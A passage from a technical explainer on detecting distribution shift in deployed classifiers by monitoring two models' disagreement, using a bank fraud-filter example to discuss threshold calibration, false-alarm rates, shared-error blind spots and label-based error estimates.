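Overlapping windows make test results correlated even if the inputs are independent. If the bank tests the latest 500 purchases after every purchase, consecutive windows share 499 purchases. A Bonferroni correction for 24,000 separate tests a day would therefore be far too strict. Correcting for only 48 tests, the number of non-overlapping windows in a day, would be too lenient, because the day's most extreme result usually comes from one of the other windows.

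A practical way to set the alarm threshold is to calibrate it on the highest value of the disagreement statistic in each monitoring period, instead of on each value separately. The operator replays many stretches of normal data through the monitor, records the highest value in each, and sets the threshold so that few of these maxima exceed it. If the monitoring period is one day and 5% of the maxima exceed the threshold, about 5% of future normal days will have a false alarm. Each stretch has to be as long as the monitoring period, and its inputs have to stay in their original order to preserve the correlation between successive values.

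Leong set the threshold at the 97th percentile of the maxima from 50 normal streams. This percentile depends on only the few largest values, so another 50 streams could give a noticeably different threshold. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the 95th percentile of the maxima from 200 simulated streams, which leaves ten maxima above the threshold. They monitored a single language model that chooses among listed options, using a CUSUM on standardised signals with an allowance of half a standard deviation.

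### Falls in disagreement and changes of direction

A shift can also make two models agree more than usual. The straight line and the curve agreed more when the inputs gathered near their crossing points. STUDD's teacher and student agreed more on the bicycle rentals when the teacher's predictions became useless but easy to copy. The same could happen at the bank if a broken data feed set every purchase amount to zero and both models approved every purchase. A one-sided test for a rise in disagreement would not detect such a failure, however severe it was.

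A two-sided test divides the false alarm rate between rises and falls. At 1% per window, the bank would raise an alarm at 33 or more disagreements or at 9 or fewer, which gives a total false alarm rate of 0.83%. The cut-off for a rise is only one higher than in the one-sided test, which lowers the chance of detecting a rise to 6% from 38% to 31%. The window must be long enough for a fall to be detectable. Even zero disagreements in 50 purchases would happen by chance 13% of the time, and the probability of seeing none drops below 0.5% only in windows of 130 or more purchases.

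For a stream, the bank can run a second CUSUM for falls,

S⁻ₜ = max(0, S⁻ₜ₋₁ + p₀ − k − dₜ),

or give half of the initial stake in a betting test to bets against disagreement. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic already covers both directions. Leong's work includes a reminder of what a one-sided test can miss. One version of a detector responded only to unusually low scores, while the shift raised them, and it failed at every level of contamination tested, up to 30%.

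The total can also stay the same while its composition changes. Suppose the 20 expected disagreements normally consist of 10 purchases that only the filter labels fraudulent and 10 that only the second model does. If a window contains 2 and 18 instead, the disagreement rate is still 4%, but thieves may have learned to evade the filter. A chi-squared test compares the observed counts Oᵢ with the expected counts Eᵢ:

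χ² = Σᵢ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ = 8²/10 + 8²/10 = 12.8.

With the total fixed at 20, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only 0.04% of the time.

Saeed and colleagues show how much the choice of what to count can matter, although they again monitored one model at a time. They applied a chi-squared test to the predicted labels in windows of 50 inputs. When only the class frequencies changed, the test detected the change in 95% of streams with a smaller model and 99% with a larger one, after about 36 inputs. CUSUM and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the models' confidence and internal features detected it in at most 1% of streams, since individual inputs still looked normal. When the subject matter changed, a CUSUM on a risk score or a distance between features detected the change in 97% to 99% of streams within about 13 inputs. The disagreement rate may also stay flat when only the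 class frequencies change, if the two models disagree equally often on every class. Counting each pair of predicted labels separately would reveal the change.

### Matching the test to the change

| Test | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial | A sudden, clear change in the disagreement rate, with a large reference sample | Too many false alarms if the reference rate is uncertain |
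| Two-proportion or Fisher's exact | The same change, with a small reference sample | Needs a larger change before it raises an alarm |
| Chi-squared on label combinations | A change in which model flags what, or in how common each label is | Unreliable formula when expected counts are small |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on divergence scores | A slight change in many scores, with or without different labels | Misses a large change in a few inputs |
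| Permutation | A change in any statistic without a known null distribution | Needs exchangeable inputs and many shuffles for strict limits |
| CUSUM | A small, lasting rise or fall | Needs an accurate reference rate and a calibrated limit |
| Page–Hinkley | A fairly abrupt, lasting change, with no separate reference data | Adapts to slow changes |
| Betting | A lasting change soon after monitoring starts, with checks at any time | Slow after a long quiet period, and needs an accurate reference rate |

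## How often these monitors raise false alarms

Published false alarm rates may be given per input, per window or per monitoring period, and all three are in use. Suppose again that the bank handles 1,000 purchases an hour and tests a window every half hour. A rate of 1% per purchase would mean 240 false alarms a day, 1% per window would mean about one every two days, and 1% per month would mean about one every eight years.

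Researchers also define false alarms differently. Some count only alarms raised when the distribution hasn't changed, while others also count alarms on real shifts that don't reduce the primary model's accuracy. A monitor can have a low false alarm rate under the first definition and a high one under the second, so two rates are comparable only if they use the same definition and the same unit.

When a monitor counts flagged inputs over a window, a small rise in the share of inputs flagged can cause many more false alarms. *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026) tested four single classifiers that look for intrusions in industrial networks. In stable conditions, each flagged just under 5% of harmless inputs. After ordinary changes in the network connection, they flagged between 5.1% and 7.6%, with the largest rise from 4.86% to 7.59%. An operator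 might count flagged inputs in windows of 500 and choose a cut-off that gives a 1% false alarm rate per window in stable conditions. If the inputs were independent, about 59% of windows would trigger an alarm after that largest rise.

### Measurements on disagreement monitors

Few studies have counted the false alarms of monitors that compare models' outputs. Leong counted them per prompt, and Nguyen and colleagues counted them per window. Sethi and Kantardzic counted them over whole streams for a monitor based on margin density, and Sá Neves and colleagues did the same for one based on critics.

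| Monitor | Condition | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence score of two safety classifiers | Safe prompts | About 5% of prompts, by choice of threshold |
| gpt-4o-mini beside a small classifier | Safe prompts | 7 of 1,000 prompts |
| gpt-4.1 beside gpt-4o-mini | Safe prompts | 0 of 150 prompts |
| D3M | Unchanged data | Below the permitted 10% of windows |
| Margin density (votes of 20 trees) | Shifts that did no harm | 0 in 6 streams |
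| Margin density (votes of 20 trees) | Security streams with unknown drifts | 2 in 4 streams |
| Critics, neural networks | Outside the periods after known drifts | 0 to 6 per stream |
| Critics, decision trees | Outside the periods after known drifts | 0 to 18 per stream |

The rows can't be ranked by alarm count alone, because a false alarm may take more work to handle with one monitor than with another. A monitor that flags 0.7% of inputs would send the bank 168 purchases a day to check, which may be fine if a clerk can check each in a minute. Six alarms in a stream of 90,000 inputs are far fewer, but each might lead to retraining. Sá Neves and colleagues also didn't count alarms within 7,500 inputs after an abrupt drift as false, so a false alarm could occur in only about 52,500 of the 90,000 inputs. At the bank's volume, six false alarms in 52,500 purchases would be nearly three a day,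 and 18 would be about eight.

D3M's low false alarm rate is partly a result of tuning. Nguyen and colleagues report detection rates only for settings that kept false alarms within the limit. They warn that D3M can raise an alarm on every window, shifted or not, if the temperature, which controls how random the sampled labels are, is too high. An operator would have to repeat the tuning and check the result on data not used for tuning.

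On the security streams, Sethi and Kantardzic counted an alarm as false if newly labelled inputs showed no significant loss of accuracy. A monitor that compared only the input features raised seven false alarms and used about 1,250 more labels per stream on average than margin density, which raised two. One of those two coincided with a drop in accuracy too small to justify retraining. This is one of the few fair comparisons between a disagreement monitor and an input monitor, because both ran on the same streams with the same definition of a false alarm.

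### When normal traffic is more varied than the reference data

All these rates depend on how closely the reference data resemble later traffic. Leong tested this with a monitor of one classifier's scores, which involved no second model. The monitor used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare recent scores with reference scores from a single collection of safe prompts. The false alarm rate was 4.3% on more prompts from that collection, but 23.4% on safe prompts from five sources, including conversations, code and creative writing. The rate fell to 2.6% after Leong recalibrated the threshold on the mixed traffic.

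The 23.4% may be too low for real traffic, because Leong had removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, and computer code made up only about 2% of what remained. CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over time, gave contradictory results that Leong hasn't reconciled. In one run its false alarm rate went to 100% on the mixed traffic, and in another it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%.

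A threshold on disagreement carries the same risk, because two models rarely disagree equally often on every kind of input. Suppose the bank's filter is equally accurate on groceries and travel, but the second model handles travel badly. The two disagree on 2% of grocery purchases and 12% of travel purchases. If travel makes up a fifth of all purchases, the overall disagreement rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%.

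In December, travel rises to 35% of purchases and the disagreement rate rises to 5.5%, though the filter is as accurate as before. A cut-off of 32 disagreements per 500 purchases gives a false alarm rate of 0.69% in ordinary months but 21% in December. The bank then gets about ten false alarms a day instead of one every three days, and December accounts for roughly three quarters of the year's false alarms.

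The bank could avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for each category or by calibrating on data that include a December. For slow, harmless changes, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which replaces old data with recent data. But a rolling reference also adapts to slow harmful shifts, as the running average in the Page–Hinkley test does.

Recalibration also needs data that the operator hasn't used for anything else. *RankShift* (2026), which monitors categories in computer logs, uses one set of normal windows as its reference, a second to set the threshold and a third to measure false alarms. With a target of 5%, the false alarm rates on three collections of logs were 3.8%, 4.1% and 4.6%. *RankShift* monitors inputs, but the same division of the data would work for disagreement rates.

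The calibration sample must also be large enough. Leong's thresholds, based on 50 unchanged streams per classifier, were meant to give a false alarm in about 3% of streams. The measured rates were 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. It would be easy to conclude that DeBERTa is harder to monitor. However, the threshold lies between the second and third highest of 50 values, and chance alone can put the true false alarm rate of such a threshold anywhere between about 1% and 12%. That range covers all four classifiers. (The measured rates are themselves rough, because all the test streams for a classifier used the same 500 prompts.)

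### What a test without false alarms proves

Leong also ran a betting test on 40 unchanged streams of scores, ten from each of four classifiers, and it raised no alarms. This doesn't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 5% per stream, because at that rate the test would still raise no alarms on 40 streams 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

The usual 95% upper limit after n quiet streams is the rate at which so clean a result would have a probability of only 2.5%:

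1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For 40 streams, this limit is 8.8%. To bring it below 1%, the operator would need at least 368 streams without a false alarm. Leong's streams had 500 inputs each, so all 40 together contain 20,000, fewer than the number of purchases the bank handles in a day. Each classifier's reference mean also came from the same 500 scores that made up its streams, which made false alarms less likely than on new data. An earlier alarm rule, which had no valid guarantee for continuous monitoring, also raised no alarms in 40 streams.

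Margin density's clean record on harmless shifts is weaker evidence still. With six streams, the upper limit is 46%, so the monitor might raise an alarm on nearly half of such shifts. (It did much better than the input monitor on the same six, and that difference is more informative than the zero.)

Short tests can also make equal false alarm rates look different. Leong tried a detector that compares a classifier's internal representations and is meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time. On 30 unchanged windows per classifier, it raised three alarms for Llama Guard and none for ShieldGemma. At a true rate of 5%, three or more alarms would occur 19% of the time and none 21% of the time, so both results are compatible with the same rate.

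Counting windows instead of streams makes the sample look larger than it is. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which is about groups of accounts that try to copy a model by querying it, gives an example with 960 windows taken from 24 weeks of traffic. If the windows were independent, finding no false alarms in them would put the rate below 0.3%. But windows from the same week share much of their traffic, and if the week is the independent unit, the limit is about 12%. (Both are one-sided limits, slightly lower than Leong's formula would give.) The bank's 1,440 windows from a quiet June likewise all come from a single month, so they are little evidence of how often the monitor would raise false alarms in December.

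### Thresholds that ignore the batch size

Some monitors compare a statistic with a conventional limit that was never calibrated. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift to see how often such monitors raise false alarms. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same 14-feature census data set. Singh tested batch sizes from 50 to 500 and repeated each simulation five times. All the detectors monitored inputs.

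One was the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring. It divides a feature's values into bins and compares the share aᵢ of the new batch in each bin with the share eᵢ of the reference data:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ).

Singh used ten bins and the customary alarm limit of 0.2. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30 days in which the data did not change, alongside the results for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

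| Batch size | Population stability index | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Kolmogorov–Smirnov with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The index rises with sampling noise as well as drift. With ten bins and a large reference sample, it averages roughly 9/n on unchanged data for a batch of size n. That is 0.18 for a batch of 50, just below the alarm limit, and 0.045 for a batch of 200. With 14 features, at least one will nearly always exceed the limit in a batch of 50, even without drift.

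This approximation doesn't explain the whole pattern. At a batch size of 100, it predicts an alarm on about 22% of days, even if any one of 14 independent features can trigger it, but Singh found alarms on 97%. Empty or nearly empty bins may account for the difference, because the logarithm gives them a lot of weight and rare categories produce many of them. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) also found high false positive rates for input-based detectors on data with categorical features.

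A disagreement monitor with a fixed limit would have the same fault. Suppose the ordinary disagreement rate is 4%, and the bank raises an alarm whenever the rate reaches 6%. If conditions don't change, it would raise false alarms in 32% of windows of 50 purchases, in 2% of windows of 500, and in almost no windows of 2,000.

Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold to account for many tests, greatly reduced false alarms. The tables don't support this, because the corrected and uncorrected rows are identical at every batch size for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the two other statistical tests compared. Singh adds that the correction made detection worse, but the table of detection rates lists only results for uncorrected thresholds.

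Singh also miscalculates the corrected threshold for 14 features, giving it as about 0.007 when 0.05/14 is 0.0036. A threshold of 0.007 would be right for seven features. Two of the three tests examine all the features at once, so they don't need a correction for the number of features.

The false alarm rates in the uncorrected rows also look too low. Even with a single feature, a valid test at the 5% level should raise an alarm on about 1.5 of 30 unchanged days. Across all batch sizes, the three tests raised alarms on 37 of 4,500 simulated days, or 0.8%, when at least 225 would be expected. The software may have applied a stricter threshold in both sets of runs, which would also explain why the rows match. Singh's result for the population stability index doesn't depend on this, but the simulation isn't reliable evidence about the benefits or drawbacks of a Bonferroni correction.

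### Comparing detectors at equal false alarm rates

A detector can always catch more shifts by raising more alarms, so detection rates mean little unless the false alarm rates match. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compares seven detectors on simulated streams of 20,000 inputs, first at their default settings and then with their false alarm rates matched. Four track the primary model's errors and three monitor inputs, one model's scores or the relation between inputs and labels, but none compares two models' outputs.

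At the default settings, an error-based detector called DDM raised alarms in 80% of the streams where nothing changed. Another, EDDM, raised a false alarm in every run. The Page–Hinkley test raised false alarms in 13% of runs and missed only 5% of drifts.

For the matched comparison, Oda tried to tune each detector to raise no alarms on a set of unchanged streams before testing it on different streams. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley could be tuned to raise none, but it then missed every drift in one of the two families of streams where the labelling rule changed. Its good result at the default setting had depended on allowing some false alarms.

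A setting that raises no false alarms on one group of streams may still raise them on another. Oda also tested a new implementation of WATCH, a monitor based on betting tests. After calibration to zero false alarms, it still raised alarms on two of five new unchanged streams, and no threshold in the range tried prevented this. This shows that the calibration had failed, although five streams are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

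Oda's own detector had no false alarms and missed no drifts in 40 runs. By the calculation above, its false alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. The detector also needs labels to detect a change in the labelling rule. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 inputs, detection came 1,000 inputs later, so a bank that waits a month for fraud labels would wait at least a month for the alarm.

Leong's stream tests contain another case where a low false alarm rate is misleading. A version of the betting test that restarts at every input raised false alarms in at most 1% of unchanged streams, fewer than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector did. But the restarting test detected none of the shifts in a simulation with Llama Guard's scores where shifted inputs gradually rose to 15% of the stream. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector caught 73% of them.

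No study seems to have compared the main disagreement monitors at the same false alarm rate. The published results for D3M and Detectron come close, but D3M was allowed twice the false alarm rate of Detectron. An operator could make the comparison with stored data by replaying the same normal weeks through each monitor and setting each threshold so that the same share of weeks contains an alarm. The operator would then check the thresholds on other normal weeks before testing all the monitors on the same artificial shifts.

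### How many alarms are true

Even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if shifts are rare. Let π be the share of windows with a shift, d the chance of an alarm in such a window, and α the false alarm rate per window. The share of alarms that are true is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)α].

Suppose one window in a thousand contains a shift, the monitor detects 90% of them, and its false alarm rate is 1%. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 contain a shift and produce 90 alarms. The other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms. So 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are true. If the bank pays for 500 labels after each alarm, it buys about 5,550 labels in response to false alarms for every true alarm.

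If the monitor caught every shift, the share of its alarms that are true would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 47%, if the monitor still detected 90% of shifts.

A stricter threshold also misses more shifts. In the earlier example, where the disagreement rate rises from 4% to 6%, a monitor with a cut-off of 28 disagreements per 500 purchases detects 67% of shifted windows, but only about 1% of its alarms would be true. Raising the cut-off to 36 would increase the share of true alarms to about 20%, but the monitor would detect only 15% of shifted windows.

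If shifts last for several windows, the bank can wait for two alarms in a row. If the windows are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, and the chance of detecting a shift in both windows is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one pair of windows in a thousand contains a shift, about 89% of double alarms are true.

The improvement depends on false alarms being independent. Sampling noise seldom produces two in a row, but in December the extra travel purchases affect every window. With the cut-off of 32, each December window has a 21% chance of raising an alarm, so two successive windows would still both raise one about 4.5% of the time, or roughly twice a day.

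## What an alarm says about lost accuracy

The primary model may be as accurate as before even when a real shift causes an alarm, and it can lose most of its accuracy without any alarm. This is because disagreement measures how much two models differ, while the bank wants to know how accurate its filter is.

### When only the correct labels change

Suppose the primary model f and the second model g stay fixed, and a monitor computes a statistic T from their outputs on n new inputs. Each output depends only on its input, so T is a function of the inputs alone:

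T = h(X₁, …, Xₙ).

If the inputs follow the same distribution as before, so does T, even if the correct labels have changed. The chance of an alarm therefore stays at the false alarm rate, for example 1% per window. Using a different statistic or window length does not help detect the change.

The argument also applies to divergence scores, internal representations and critics. A critic learns from old labelled data and new inputs, and neither contains information about the new labels. The error bound based on disagreement discrepancy also lacks this information. Only a model that learns from new labels can be an exception, as Katz's shadow model is.

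In the extreme case, every honest kind of purchase becomes fraudulent overnight, and vice versa. A filter's accuracy falls from 97% to 3%, but it still disagrees with the second model on 4% of purchases.

Solozobov's monitor missed a milder concept shift. Solozobov relabelled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate without changing their features. Over five monthly windows, the classifier's F-measure fell from 0.162 to 0.008, while the combined label-free score differed by less than 0.001 from its value on the original data.

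Disagreement wasn't part of that experiment, but Solozobov rates it as moderately able to detect a change in P(Y|X), because different architectures may respond differently to the same change. A fixed model's output depends only on its inputs, so the models can respond to such a change only if the inputs change too, as they often do in fraud, or if the models have learned from new labels.

### Errors that both models make

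The other blind spot appears when the inputs do change but both models make the same mistakes on them. Suppose the bank's filter ordinarily errs on 3% of purchases and the second model on 5%, and both err on the same 2%:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter right** | 94% | 3% |
| **Filter wrong** | 1% | 2% |

With two classes, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the disagreement rate is 1% + 3% = 4%. In general, let e_f and e_g be the two error rates and a the rate of joint error. The filter alone is wrong on e_f − a of the inputs and the second model alone on e_g − a. Adding these gives

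D = e_f + e_g − 2a.

With more than two classes, two wrong models can also give different wrong labels, and the share of inputs on which they do so has to be added to D.

The same disagreement rate can therefore accompany very different error rates:

| Situation | Filter's error | Second model's error | Joint error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Filter alone gets worse | 7% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
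| Second model alone gets worse | 3% | 9% | 2% | 8% |
| Neither gets worse, but they stop erring together | 3% | 5% | 0% | 8% |
| Both make the same new mistakes | 13% | 15% | 12% | 4% |

In the last row, the filter makes more than four times as many errors as usual and the monitor has nothing to detect.

D can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, so it sets a minimum for that sum. If the bank's models disagree on 12% of purchases, their error rates now total at least 12%, up from 8%, so at least one model has become less accurate. A rise in D from 4% to 6% doesn't prove that either model has become less accurate, even if the rise is far too large to be chance, because 6% is still below the original total of 8%.

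*Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) cites earlier findings that the disagreement rate of two models can closely approximate their test error, and that the two are equal if the models are suitably calibrated (roughly, if they are right 80% of the time when they are 80% confident). With two classes, if each model has error rate e and both are wrong on a fraction a of inputs, their disagreement rate is D = 2e − 2a. This equals e only if exactly half of each model's errors are shared, and a distribution shift can change that proportion.

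### When disagreement follows accuracy

In 2022, Baek and colleagues plotted the disagreement of many pairs of networks on shifted data against their disagreement on old data, and reported that the points often lie close to a straight line. The networks' error rates on the two data sets, plotted the same way, often lie close to the same line.

The first line requires no labels, so an operator can use it to estimate the second. If the pairs follow D_new = 1.5 × D_old + 1%, a filter that errs on 3% of old purchases should err on about 5.5% of the new ones. But this method requires several models, because a bank with one filter and one second model has only a single point, which isn't enough to determine a line.

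Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, worked out when the line should appear in a simple kind of network. Its first layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the second. The inputs follow a normal distribution whose covariances change in the shift, and disagreement is the mean squared difference between two networks' outputs. Their results depend on how the two networks differ:

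- If the networks have different random weights, the line is exact, whether or not they share their training data. This requires more random features than training examples and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights).
- With regularisation, the line is only approximate.
- If the networks share their random weights and differ only in their training data, there is no line.
- With fewer features than training examples, there is no line for any of these pairs.

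Even where the disagreement line is exact, only its slope is sure to match that of the error line. Their intercepts can differ, so an estimate based on disagreement may be off by a constant amount.

Lee and colleagues then trained such networks on real images. Disagreement followed a line on all three data sets, but the errors did not clearly do so, especially on small photographs with added fog and on tissue slides from another hospital. The researchers attribute this to changes in the relation between image and label, which disagreement can't reflect. A line in the disagreement is therefore no evidence that the errors also follow one.

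### Comparing full probabilities

Schirmer and colleagues asked whether the estimates improve when disagreement takes account of all the class probabilities instead of only the top label. One of their measures is the Hellinger distance,

H = (1/√2) √[Σₖ (√p_f(k) − √p_g(k))²],

where p_f(k) and p_g(k) are the two models' probabilities for class k. It is 0 for identical probabilities and at most 1. The square roots give more weight to differences between small probabilities. With two classes, probabilities of 0.01 and 0.06 are 0.10 apart, while 0.50 and 0.55 are only 0.035 apart.

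The experiments covered all 171 pairs of 19 image classifiers, on two sets of photographs with 18 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The Hellinger distance gave the most accurate estimates on 17 of the 22 shifts where every measure followed a line closely. For light fog on CIFAR-10, its estimate was off by 0.7%, compared with 2.3% for the estimate based on top labels.

Those 22 are only about an eighth of the 180 shifts, and most are mild. Over all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, top labels had a lower median error, 8.1% compared with 10.2% for the Hellinger distance. Hellinger disagreement also predicts the average Hellinger distance between a model's probabilities and the correct label, rather than the share of wrong labels, so a smaller percentage error doesn't make it the better guide to accuracy.

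The linear relationship weakened as the models' calibration got worse, whichever measure was used. A measure can also be good at detecting a shift but poor at estimating how much it hurt performance. A symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between probabilities, was among the best at telling corrupted images from clean ones but had the largest median error (19.6%) in estimating performance.

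### Whether harmless shifts leave models in agreement

Solozobov argues that disagreement gives fewer false alarms than indicators based on one model, because a benign shift doesn't affect the decision boundary and so the models continue to agree. This is a prediction, since Solozobov didn't test disagreement.

The reasoning holds if both models stay accurate, because D can't exceed e_f + e_g. But a shift is benign if the *primary* model stays accurate, even if the second model fails. If the second model fails alone, every new error it makes adds a disagreement. This happened at the bank when travel purchases rose in December, and with the simplified transformers of Friedman and colleagues on new bracket patterns. The risk is greatest in the strict case of a complex primary model and a simple second one, because the second model is likely to fail first.

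In one test that comes close to checking the claim, *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues monitored two prior-fitted networks, TabPFN and TabICL. These large models for tables learn from millions of artificial data sets, then classify new rows after reading some labelled examples, without further training.

The CALD monitor briefly retrains the network's last layers to give correct labels on a small set of old rows and labels that differ from its earlier ones on a batch of new rows. These goals conflict when the new rows resemble the old ones, which keeps the loss on the old rows high. They conflict less when the new rows are unfamiliar, so the loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when this loss is below the 5th percentile of the losses from 50 runs on unchanged data.

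They used 14 data sets with known shifts and called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points. The table gives their average results over the seven harmful and the seven benign shifts, for batches of 128 rows.

| Monitor | Harmful batches flagged | Benign batches left alone |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Average top probability of the model itself | 95% | 45% |
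| GradOrth, based on one model's gradients | 76% | 64% |
| Comparison of feature distributions (MMD) | 94% | 17% |

CALD raised far fewer alarms over benign shifts than the comparison of features did. Its advantage over the model's own confidence was much smaller, and GradOrth did better than CALD on TabPFN. As far as one critic-based monitor can test it, Solozobov's claim holds up well against monitors of the inputs but not clearly against other monitors of a single model. The comparison also flatters CALD a little, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate for each data set using known shifted data. (They report similar average detection with a fixed rate.)

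Results on individual datasets differ widely from the averages. On records of hospital readmissions for diabetes, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but CALD flagged 92% of batches with TabPFN and all of them with TabICL. On census incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points and CALD flagged no batches. It also flagged nearly every batch of a bank's marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points. That drop counts as benign here, though many operators would want to know about it.

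Nguyen and colleagues explain the alarms over benign shifts with a simple identity. Let M be the set of all combinations of input and label that the primary model gets wrong. The change in its error rate is

R_T − R_S = P_new(M) − P_old(M),

so only movement into or out of M affects accuracy. CALD responds to changes anywhere in the data. In experiments with artificial data, it ignored a small harmless displacement of the inputs but raised alarms over larger ones.

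The disagreement rate, in turn, changes only when the data shift into or out of the set of disputed inputs. That set overlaps with M only where the primary model alone is wrong, which is 1% of purchases in the bank's first table. Disputed inputs outside M cause false alarms, and the errors in M that both models make go unnoticed.

### What to do after an alarm

The bank can begin by looking at the disputed purchases. If they all come from one merchant, or all have an amount of zero, the cause may be a faulty data feed, which the bank should repair before considering retraining. It should also check which model flags them as fraudulent, since purchases that only the second model flags could be attacks on the filter.

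To learn whether the filter has become less accurate, the bank needs labels, for instance from investigators who call the cardholders. Checking only the purchases on which the models disagree would miss every error they share, so the bank also has to check a random sample of the purchases on which they agree.

Suppose the disagreement rate has risen to 6%. Investigators check 30 randomly chosen disputed purchases and find the filter wrong on 18. They also check 200 undisputed ones and find both models wrong on 8. The filter's estimated error rate is

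0.06 × 18/30 + 0.94 × 8/200 = 3.6% + 3.8% = 7.4%.

The disputed purchases alone would have given an estimate of 3.6%, only slightly above the usual 3%. The standard error of the full estimate is about 1.4 points, so the filter has almost certainly become worse. The second model's estimate is 2.4% + 3.8% = 6.2%, close enough to its usual 5% that the difference could be noise.

| What the labels show | Response |
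|---|---|
| The filter's error rate has risen | Retrain the filter on recent labelled purchases, then refit the second model if it imitates the filter |
| Only the second model's error rate has risen | Keep the filter, and retrain or replace the second model |
| Neither error rate has risen | Keep both models, and recalibrate the monitor to the new ordinary disagreement rate |

The third response requires a large enough sample. Recalibrating after a harmful shift would teach the monitor to treat the damage as normal.

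Labelling only after alarms leaves both blind spots in place. Solozobov therefore recommends regular checks against true labels, at intervals shorter than the longest gap the operator can tolerate. When label-free indicators disagree, Solozobov suggests more manual review or faster labelling of a sample, rather than trusting either indicator.

### Monitoring an estimate of the error

Some monitors try to track the primary model's error. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this with true labels, and raise an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts the size of the primary model's error on each input.

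Such predictions are usually poor, so they use them only to sort inputs into high and low error. On old labelled data, they choose a cut-off for the predicted error so that at most 20% of the flagged inputs actually have a low error, while flagging as many of the high-error inputs as possible. In service, the monitor tracks the share of inputs it flags. The share with a truly high error is at least

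P(flagged) − P(flagged, but error low).

The monitor can measure the first term on new inputs but has to take the second from the old data. The limit on false alarms therefore depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged inputs don't become more common. An operator without labels can't check this assumption, but in the experiments it held about half the time and otherwise failed by a small margin, often less than one percentage point.

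The experiments mainly used a second, more sensitive version of the test, which in effect raises an alarm when the share of flagged inputs rises. It will therefore raise an alarm after a benign shift toward inputs that look difficult, but not after a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

Across thousands of artificial shifts in four data sets, the monitor caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors directly caught 67%, with 41% false alarms. On US census data, with models trained in one state and used in others, the monitor caught 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

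### Correcting disagreement with a few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add a small number of true labels. A second model labels all the other inputs. When the error measure is the share of wrong labels, the primary model's apparent error against those labels is simply the disagreement rate. A random labelled sample then corrects it:

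estimated error = D on unlabelled inputs + (error rate − D) on labelled inputs.

Suppose the bank's models disagree on 6% of 10,000 unlabelled purchases. In a random sample of 500 labelled purchases, the filter errs on 37 (7.4%) and disagrees with the second model on 28 (5.6%). Adding the difference of 1.8 percentage points to the 6% gives an estimated error rate of 7.8% for the filter. This estimate is correct on average however bad the second model is. It also accounts for concept shift and for purchases that both models get wrong, because the labels reflect both.

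A bad second model makes the estimate noisier. With two classes, a labelled purchase contributes to the correction only when the second model is wrong. So with plenty of unlabelled data, the variance per label is roughly the second model's error rate, whereas with labels alone it is roughly the filter's error rate. If the filter errs on 7.4% of purchases and the second model on 1%, each label is as informative as about seven labels used alone. If the second model is less accurate than the filter, the correction adds more noise than it removes. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both disagreement terms by a weight, learned from earlier data, that shrinks toward zero when the second model is of little use.

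In the tests, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. The first primary model was an image classifier whose inputs grew gradually noisier, and the second model was a much deeper network. The classifier's error passed the permitted level at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, while a monitor that used only the labels raised one at step 800 and a label-free monitor from 2025 never did. For a small language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. Stronger second models led to earlier alarms for this language model, from step 509 with the weakest to step 450 with GPT-4.1.

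These gains are modest, and the monitor still needed hundreds of labels. The standard setting also allowed a high chance of a false alarm, up to 25% over the whole monitoring period. But this limit holds without any assumption about the second model, as long as the labelled inputs are a random sample of current traffic. A bank that waits a month for customers to report fraud would have to pay investigators to label such a sample sooner.

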